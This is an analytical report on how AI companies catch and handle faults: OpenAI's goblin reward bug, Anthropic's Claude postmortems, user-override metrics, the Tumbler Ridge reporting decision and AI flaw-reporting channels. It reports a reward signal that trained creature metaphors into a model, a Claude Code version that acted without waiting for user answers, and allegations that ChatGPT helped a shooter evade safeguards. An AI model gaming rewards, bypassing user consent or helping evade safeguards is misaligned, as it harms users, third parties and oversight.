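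This time the trial at least measured the right thing. But small trials are poor at detecting rare harms, as OpenAI had noted in the GPT-5.1 card. As an invented example, suppose the old model gives one harmful answer in 100,000 and the trial covers 200,000 answers. The old model would produce about two harmful answers. A new model with twice that rate would produce four on average, but there would be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer and concluding that nothing had changed.

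OpenAI has become more open about known faults. The GPT-5.1 and August 2026 cards both report where the new models did worse. According to *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI went further in September 2026, publishing six reports of misbehaving models and a framework for releasing such reports sooner, whether or not it has explained or fixed the behaviour.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley told staff in October 2025 that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

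### Goblins

After the rollback, OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several personalities. It did so, but one of them, called Nerdy, introduced a new fault. A reward signal used in its training unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how long the company took to find the cause.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. The company didn't find this especially alarming and left the cause unexplained.

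That was a reasonable judgement about harm, since goblin metaphors are harmless. But triage by harm had no category for a harmless change that nobody could explain. A faulty reward had caused this one, and the same kind of training mistake could just as easily have encouraged something dangerous.

Mentions of creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Engineers then found that the personality's reward signal tended to favour answers with creature words, and that the tendency had spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and had developed the same tendency, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding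 tool, not to mention goblins.

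## Claude quality complaints: user reports that internal tests did not confirm

OpenAI could act quickly on the complaints about GPT-4o partly because users' screenshots made the fault obvious. Anthropic had a harder time in August 2025, when users began complaining that its model, Claude, was giving worse answers. The bad answers came and went, many users saw none, and Anthropic's own tests didn't show the problem.

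The complaints were justified. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three separate faults that the company's tests had missed in the systems that run Claude. In April 2026 the company published another postmortem, about three new faults that its tests had also missed.

### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic offers several Claude models, including Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and runs them on three kinds of chip. The faults were in the software that sends requests to the chips and turns the models' calculations into text.

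A routing error that began on 5 August sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

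*Output corruption* began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

A sampling bug began at about the same time. To write each word, a language model calculates the probability of every possible next word, or piece of a word, and picks one of the likelier ones. Anthropic's shortcut for finding the likeliest candidates sometimes left out the most likely one. The company confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

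An earlier workaround had been hiding the faulty shortcut. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable word. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and the shortcut's errors reached users.

Anthropic gave no share of requests for the output corruption or the sampling bug.

### Why some users saw many bad answers and others saw none

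Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests would probably go there too. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users each send ten requests, and 80 of the 10,000 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong server. If each request were routed independently, about 77 users would have at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992¹⁰ ≈ 0.077), and nearly all of them would have only one. With completely sticky routing, eight users would have all ten requests misrouted and would be sure that Claude was broken, while the other 992 would have none misrouted and would mostly disagree.

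About 30% of Claude Code users eventually had at least one message misrouted. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. For customers who bought access through a cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

### How an average hides a fault

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Claude completes 80% of a set of test tasks when it works properly but only 50% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score is

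*0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 50% = 79.76%*

The score has dropped by 0.24 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 tasks, random variation alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from random variation, engineers would need to run about 440,000 tasks before the fault and another 440,000 after it. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, the score would fall to 75.2%, and engineers would need only about 1,200 tasks before the fault and 1,200 after it.

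The fault is much easier to see if engineers compare the two kinds of server, because the gap is then 30 points and 36 tasks on each kind would be enough to detect it. But they have to think of splitting the results by server, when they could also split them by model, chip, software version or length of conversation.

Anthropic's tests may have been even less likely to catch the routing error than this example suggests. The company later promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, so some of the earlier tests probably ran elsewhere and never reached the wrong servers.

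### From complaint to cause

The first reports, in early August, were hard to distinguish from users' usual complaints. Claude's answers vary from one run to the next, so some users are always disappointed. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

Anthropic's tests did not confirm these reports, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the error message and correct it. A test that checks only the finished program would count that as a success, even though a user would have waited longer and seen the mistake.

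Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, as complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then the output corruption and the sampling bug had appeared alongside the routing error, and users were describing different symptoms on different models and platforms. No single cause would have explained all the reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change to the servers. A chart of complaints marked with every recent change, including routine ones, might have shown the connection. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no clear way to link reports to its changes.

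Privacy rules also made diagnosis harder. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. Users could report a bad answer with the /bug command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in the Claude apps. If they complained only on social media, engineers often couldn't see what had gone wrong. Even with an example, engineers might not be able to reproduce the fault. The sampling bug could spoil an answer and then disappear when someone repeated the prompt, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

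Loosening the privacy rules would speed up such investigations, but it would expose many people's conversations to find faults that affect a few. Asking users for consent is better. In May 2026, Claude Code's /feedback command gained an option to attach sessions from the previous day or week, according to *This week in Claude*. That should help with faults that develop over a long session, but it will help less when customers aren't allowed to share their employer's code.

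### What Anthropic fixed, and when it told users

Anthropic removed the faulty setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. The routing correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September, and it had still not fully reached Amazon's on 17 September. Anthropic also undid the sampling change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Users then reported problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, so engineers undid the change there on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change for that model anyway, which is a sensible response to a report nobody can reproduce if the suspected change is easy to undo.

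The first public notice that Willison recorded came at the end of August and covered 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1. Anthropic blamed an update, which it had already rolled back for Opus 4.1. The dates match those of the output corruption, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. Anthropic had apparently removed a bad change from one model without checking whether the same change was harming another.

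Anthropic told users about the faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on 9 September, after the first fixes, in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices. Anyone who had noticed the routing error when it began had waited five weeks for confirmation. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a customer complained that many users had been paying $200 a month during those weeks, and that the company had admitted the problem only after public shaming.

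Anthropic replied in the postmortem that it never reduces Claude's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that the early reports had been hard to interpret. It also conceded that it had fallen short of its own standard. The problem was hard to diagnose, which explains the slow repair. That is a weaker excuse for the slow announcement, because a company can tell users it is investigating complaints before it knows the cause.

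Anthropic promised continuous testing on live systems, tests that could better distinguish a working version of Claude from a broken one, and tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

### The complaints of spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The models were unaffected.

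The first change, on 4 March, was to Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. Some users had complained that at high effort it reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had done only slightly worse in its tests. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company restored the higher default on 7 April. The two complaints probably came from users who wanted different things from the setting.

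A *forgetting bug* followed on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to save time. Instead it cleared older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users reported that Claude was forgetful and that their allowances ran out faster. These problems seemed unrelated, but Anthropic believes the bug caused the second as well.

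The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. A change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop in performance. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

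Much of the public argument concerned an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD. It found that Claude Code had begun reading fewer files before editing, making more mistakes and needing more intervention from users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that many users also accused Anthropic of quietly lowering the effort setting. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered that a pop-up had announced the change. Both accounts can be right, because someone who dismisses a pop-up while working may not realise that worse answers could follow.

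Cherny, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that part of the analysis was probably based on a misreading of the data, because a recent update hid the model's reasoning from saved transcripts without reducing it. He also acknowledged two changes that would have affected how much the model reasoned. One, in early February, let the model decide how much to reason about each task, and the other, in March, lowered the effort setting, as Nolan reports. The February change came before all three faults in the postmortem, so those faults may not account for everything the analysis measured.

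Cherny replied about four hours after the Hacker News thread *Issue* opened on 6 April. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting the next day, though it attributes the decision to feedback from customers in general.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse to save computing power, which the company denied. The suspicion was understandable, since medium effort uses less computing power, but it doesn't fit the forgetting bug, which made Anthropic's servers reprocess more text. Willison, who had been cautious about such complaints in 2025, concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that these were "grounded in real problems".

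### Whether the earlier promises helped

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Output corruption | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Sampling bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 |
| Lower effort setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Forgetting bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

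Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March 2026, within days or weeks of the first change, whereas in 2025 it had taken most of August to start. This time it could also confirm immediately that the servers were working properly, perhaps because of the tests it had promised in September 2025, although it doesn't make that connection itself.

In 2026, users still waited just as long for a full explanation. The postmortem came 50 days after the first fault began, compared with 43 days in 2025. Anthropic's September promises were mainly about its servers, while the new faults were in Claude Code. A test that sends fresh questions to a server can't find a bug that appears only after a user has been away for an hour. Better diagnosis wouldn't have shortened the longest delay in the table either, because Anthropic knew from the start that it had lowered the effort setting but took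 a month to decide that the complaints outweighed the benefit of faster answers.

In April, Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and gradual releases of anything that might make Claude less intelligent. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. That is a good idea, but it would have done little about the forgetting bug, which rarely appeared in the public version either. Better code review might have caught it. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given the faulty code and related code from other parts of the system to review, but Opus 4.6 did not.

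### Overrides of a coding agent

Users can override a coding agent by interrupting it, refusing a step or plan it proposes, or undoing its work. Anthropic can count these overrides without reading the conversation, which makes them an attractive measure where privacy rules restrict what engineers can read.

Users rarely refuse single steps. In March 2026, they approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Permission requests can arrive dozens of times a day and mostly concern routine commands, so people click through them. They have more reason to read a plan, so a rise in rejected plans would be a better warning that something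 was wrong.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Suppose one request in 1,000 is this dangerous and users refuse 3% of the others. The overall refusal rate would be 3.01%. If the agent proposed twice as many dangerous commands, the rate would rise only to 3.02%.

Interruptions are more informative but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Experienced users let Claude work without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, and they step in when they see something going wrong.

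The average therefore depends on who is using the product. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If a group of only experienced users doubled in size because beginners joined, its interruption rate would fall from 9% to 7% with no change in quality. If a fault then raised everyone's rate by a quarter, the average would be 8.75%, still below the original 9%.

People also interrupt Claude for reasons unrelated to faults. In at least 19% of interruptions, they had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. In 32%, they were correcting Claude or supplying missing technical context, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the 500,000 interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

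Comparing similar users and sessions would avoid some of these problems. For instance, if interruptions had jumped after 26 March only in sessions that users resumed after an hour's break, that would have suggested the forgetting bug was the cause. Anthropic's April postmortem includes no interruption figures, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

As in the Kenyan clinics, a low number of overrides doesn't necessarily mean there were few mistakes. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Judgement calls like these often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily accepting mistakes. But a developer who took their agreement as independent confirmation of the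 agent's choice would be badly misled.

Claude Code sometimes stops to ask its user a question, which gives the user a chance to override it. Users lost that chance for a few days in July 2026. A version released on 1 July waited 60 seconds and then carried on without an answer, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*. The engineer responsible, Thariq Shihipar, said on Hacker News that users had complained about questions holding up long jobs. He apologised that the change wasn't optional or listed in the release notes. Some users had come to rely on the questions as a safety check, though he hadn't designed them as one.

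Anthropic changed the default again on 3 July, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) records. Some users thanked Shihipar for his openness, while others wanted Anthropic's leaders to explain how the change had passed review. One user suggested separate stable and experimental versions so that cautious users could wait.

Anthropic's staff had given good feedback on the change. According to Willison (2026), who interviewed Shihipar and a colleague, employees get Claude Code's new features first, and the company releases only those they keep using. Those employees are probably more used to leaving an agent unattended than most customers are, so their approval was weak evidence that customers would want the agent to stop waiting for them.

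## The Tumbler Ridge account: flagged and banned by OpenAI, not reported to police

In June 2025, OpenAI staff read alarming conversations in which a ChatGPT user had written about gun violence. They disagreed about whom to tell. Staff banned the account, but nobody told the police.

On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teacher and five children at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

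Unlike the earlier cases, which concerned faults in a system, this one involved a sign of danger from a user. The victims' families allege that ChatGPT was also faulty.

### What OpenAI did in June 2025

OpenAI explained its decision most fully in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policies, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

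About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police because they saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", according to The Next Web (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

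### Where the report stopped

OpenAI completed capture and triage, two of the seven steps from report to repair, but stopped at routing and did not report the account to the police. Only the police could have visited the user, asked her family about weapons or looked up earlier calls to the house, and they didn't know they had a reason to.

Trained people read these conversations and somebody made a decision, whereas the angry comments at the Boston hospitals had no assigned reader. More or faster reviewers would have changed nothing unless they had applied a different rule or had the authority to call the police themselves.

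A decision not to call the police is also harder to correct than an unread comment, because nobody outside the company knows about it. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but the people endangered by a decision not to call the police don't know they have any reason to appeal it.

The ban was a weak remedy. It kept a possible attacker off ChatGPT only until she opened another account. It also meant OpenAI could no longer monitor her conversations on the banned account, so any evidence that her plans had become more definite would appear where its reviewers weren't looking. A company that bans someone for planning violence and tells nobody relies heavily on its system for spotting new accounts. OpenAI learned from the news, eight months after the ban, that this system had failed.

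### The old rule and the new one

OpenAI hasn't published the full criteria it used in June 2025. O'Leary's letter suggests that those criteria relied heavily on whether a user had discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, because she describes the later criteria as more flexible on this point. Under the new criteria, a user may count as a risk of imminent violence without having mentioned any of the three. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today.

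The rule still includes the word "imminent". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The attack came about eight months after the June 2025 ban, so it wasn't imminent at that time in the ordinary sense of the word, and a reviewer applying the rule literally could make the same decision again. OpenAI must now be reading "imminent" more loosely, but outsiders can't tell how loosely.

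According to the letter, OpenAI had started consulting outside experts about its criteria "several months" earlier, which means before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by January, staff could have used them to review the accounts banned for violence in the previous year, and might have found this one. The letter doesn't mention any such review. A company that changes its reporting threshold should apply the new one to old cases, at least those its own staff had wanted to report.

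Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Solomon said afterwards that Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", and that he was disappointed to hear no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later O'Leary promised the direct contact for Canadian police that the ministers had requested. She also promised better detection of returning users, regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds, help from local services for distressed users, and openness about referrals.

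In October OpenAI announced further limits, including giving teenagers less practical information about weapons. It also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report would be far more useful if it included the numbers of accounts that staff reviewed, accounts they referred, and referrals that the police considered a real threat.

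### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Seven more suits followed in federal court in San Francisco in April, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more in September. British Columbia also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California that month, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

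One dispute is about who made the decision. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled their recommendation to tell the RCMP. One complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, who heads the team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman approved it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

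Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations had played any part. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. In the statement quoted by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, he doesn't name the person who made the decision.

The other main dispute is about ChatGPT's own behaviour. The April suits allege that GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the sycophancy complaints, was built to reinforce violent thoughts instead of challenging them. An amended complaint, made public in December, alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker 3D-print a high-capacity magazine and wrote elaborate mass shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). Associated Press' *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations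 before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the chatbot of helping her evade its safeguards. OpenAI responded to the April suits by saying that it had "zero tolerance" for people using its tools to assist in violence and had already strengthened its safeguards.

If these allegations are true, and staff read any of the exchanges in June 2025, they saw evidence of both a dangerous user and a flaw in ChatGPT. The two questions O'Leary describes were both about the user. A reviewer could answer them correctly, ban the account, and never tell the engineers that the model had given answers it should have refused. The next person who asked could then get the same answers. Adding a third question, about whether the model had responded as it should, would take little extra work.

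No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found weapons, or they might have spoken briefly with a teenager who said she was writing a story.

In April Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. The lawyer kylaleelawyer writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

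British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to hand over certain documents. In October, OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company may have good legal grounds, but until a court or regulator publishes the internal records, outsiders have only leaks, allegations and OpenAI's summary.

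### How many people a lower threshold would report

A lower threshold for reporting users to police would apply to everyone whose conversations resemble the attacker's, and on a very large service most of those people will never hurt anyone. This is easy to overlook after an attack, when a lower threshold looks obviously right.

All the rates in this example are invented. A chatbot has a billion users, and in a year one in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people, writes something alarming enough to reach a human reviewer. One in 1,000 of these people, or 100, is really planning an attack. Under the strict rule, reviewers report 30% of the planners and 0.2% of the others. The looser rule raises those rates to 80% and 5%.

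| Rule | Planners reported | Others reported | Total | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 200 | 230 | 13% |
| Looser | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 | 1.6% |
| Report everyone reviewed | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the strict rule to the looser one catches 50 more planners but also reports about 4,800 more people who weren't going to do anything, or 96 for each extra planner. Reporting everyone catches only 20 more planners than the looser rule, and reports over 4,700 more harmless people for each of them.

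The looser rule would send police around the world about 14 reports a day, which a large company could manage. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation with an American clearinghouse from January to June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The problem with the looser rule is its effect on the 4,995 people.

If police stop one in five of the planners they hear about, the looser rule prevents ten more attacks a year, with roughly 480 people wrongly reported for each attack prevented. Many people would accept 480 awkward conversations with a police officer to prevent a school shooting, but fewer would accept 480 armed raids. So the right threshold depends partly on what the police do with a report, which OpenAI doesn't control and which varies widely between countries.

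The answer also depends on how common planners are among the people reviewed. If they were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, OpenAI would report 800 planners and 4,950 others under the looser rule. About 14% of those reports would be right, slightly more than under the strict rule in the table. OpenAI could estimate how common planners are if police told it the outcomes of its referrals. Without that information, it can count the missed attacks that make the news, but not the people it reported who weren't planning one.

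### The case for telling the police

A company that reads a threat may be the only one that knows about it. The people in danger can't protect themselves, and they never agreed to bear the risk of the company not reporting it. The police can also combine a report with facts OpenAI can't see, such as a gun in the house or a worried call from a teacher. A conversation that looks ambiguous on its own might then look urgent, so the company is poorly placed to require strong evidence before reporting it.

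California, where most of these suits are, recognises a similar duty for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company is less able to judge whether a threat is serious than a therapist who has met the patient, and the victim in *Tarasoff* was identifiable. A referral to police also may not be enough. The therapist in *Tarasoff* had told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go.

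Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He argues that the only people now looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal duty would at least stop a company that may be embarrassed by a referral from choosing the threshold for reporting. It would be separate from the newer laws on reporting AI incidents to regulators, which mainly cover what the systems do.

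### The case against a lower threshold

People write about violence when they draft thrillers, study massacres, rage about an ex-husband or joke in bad taste. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they have no wish to act on. A reviewer who sees only the text can easily mistake any of these for a plan.

A mistaken report can harm someone long after the police leave. Neighbours may have seen the police car, an employer may hear about the visit, and the report may stay in a police file that the person never sees. Where the police persecute dissidents or gay people, an officer responding to a mistaken report may find another reason to arrest the person.

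A lower threshold would also affect people who are never reported. Someone frightened by their own anger might talk to a chatbot because they can't face telling a doctor. If they learn that the company may call the police, they may tell no one, and so lose the chance to be encouraged to get help. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University quoted by NPR, worries that overly strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to those who need them, and sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech.

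Real planners might also keep quiet, or move to a model running on their own computer. But in the invented example, the looser rule would have to drive away more than five-eighths of them before it caught fewer than the strict rule (80 × ⅜ = 30), so losing planners is a fairly weak objection. The loss to people who need help is a stronger objection, but nobody has good figures for it.

Canadian authorities have criticised OpenAI over both its disclosures to police and its handling of privacy. While ministers were asking it to tell the police more, the federal privacy commissioner and those of three provinces were finishing a joint investigation that began in 2023 after a complaint. The investigation found that the company had failed to respect privacy laws, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.

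OpenAI could catch a case like this one without lowering the threshold for every account. This account stood out in June 2025 because several of the people who read the conversations wanted to call the police. OpenAI could send every case where its reviewers disagree about a referral to an independent threat assessor, who could contact a family member or a local crisis team before involving armed officers. That would probably add far fewer wrongful reports than a looser rule for everyone. It would also have given the worried employees somewhere to take their objection after the company's leaders turned it down.

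The child exploitation reports already work in a similar way. They go first to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes them on to the police. No equivalent clearinghouse handles threats of violence that AI companies find.

### Flagged messages about self-harm

By NPR's count, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies before the September suits, over suicides, shootings and other harm to chatbot users. In one of the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards.

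If the parents are right, this case was much more like the hospital comments than Tumbler Ridge. The software scored each message, but nobody was responsible for acting on the scores. A different threshold for calling the police would have made no difference, because nobody read the flags.

In 2025, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI said that it sent threats against other people to human reviewers, who could report them to the police, while ChatGPT itself would steer suicidal users towards help. It makes sense to keep the police out of most cases involving suicidal users, since a visit from them can frighten someone who is already desperate. But this approach depends on the model behaving well, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which distressed users may be having.

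Telling a parent is more promising than telling the police. Since autumn 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's may get an alert if OpenAI's software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert contains only what parents need to keep the teenager safe, not the conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be alerted in the same way.

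These alerts need testing like any other remedy. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found the alerts had not worked as intended. Parents, like hospital clinicians, can't report a missing alert if they don't know it should have been sent, so someone has to test the system with fictional teenage users.

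## Outside researchers' reports: twelve channels and a shared form

Anyone can test a chatbot by posing as a fictional user, and many of these testers work outside the company that built it. They can't change the model or read its logs, so when they find a flaw they have to report it to someone who can, and finding out whom to tell can be hard.

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software have a standard procedure called *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing the details. Many makers also run a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for such reports. AI companies have adopted both practices, though often for only some of the problems in their models.

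Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security bodies and universities. They then built a shared form, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several organisations.

### Five problems with the existing channels

Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers. OpenAI has two, and Anthropic and Google have one each. Most of the others belong to public databases of AI incidents or to security organisations. The security organisations include the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers deal with flaws that affect several products.

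Only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other affected organisations. The shortest form, which OpenAI runs through the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the longest, from the American non-profit MITRE, has 53.

Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know that these channels existed, or which one to use for a particular flaw. Even fewer had heard of the security organisations that coordinate repairs. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and some researchers post what they find on social media instead. Such posts got OpenAI's attention when ChatGPT started flattering users, but they are a bad way to report a flaw that other people could exploit.

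Researchers also struggle to tell which flaws a channel accepts. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes alignment issues, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads). Yet Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them. Google may have changed its rules between the two accounts, or the accounts may use the terms differently.

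The forms also collect different information and classify harm differently. Reporters therefore have to rewrite a report for each recipient, and recipients often don't get the details they need for triage. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

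Developers rarely seem to pass reports on to each other, even when their models might share the flaw. Eight channels have a process for sharing reports, including three of the four run by developers, but the survey didn't record how often anyone used it. A company has little commercial reason to help a competitor repair its product. If a researcher reports a flaw to only one developer, the others may not find out until somebody exploits it.

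The last problem is that researchers could break the law by attaching evidence to a report. Some image and video models can produce sexual images of children, and possessing such an image can be a crime, even for someone who wants to report it. Of the 12 forms, only the AI Incident Database's gave guidance on this, though Google has a separate page for reporting illegal content.

### Why the model's name is not enough

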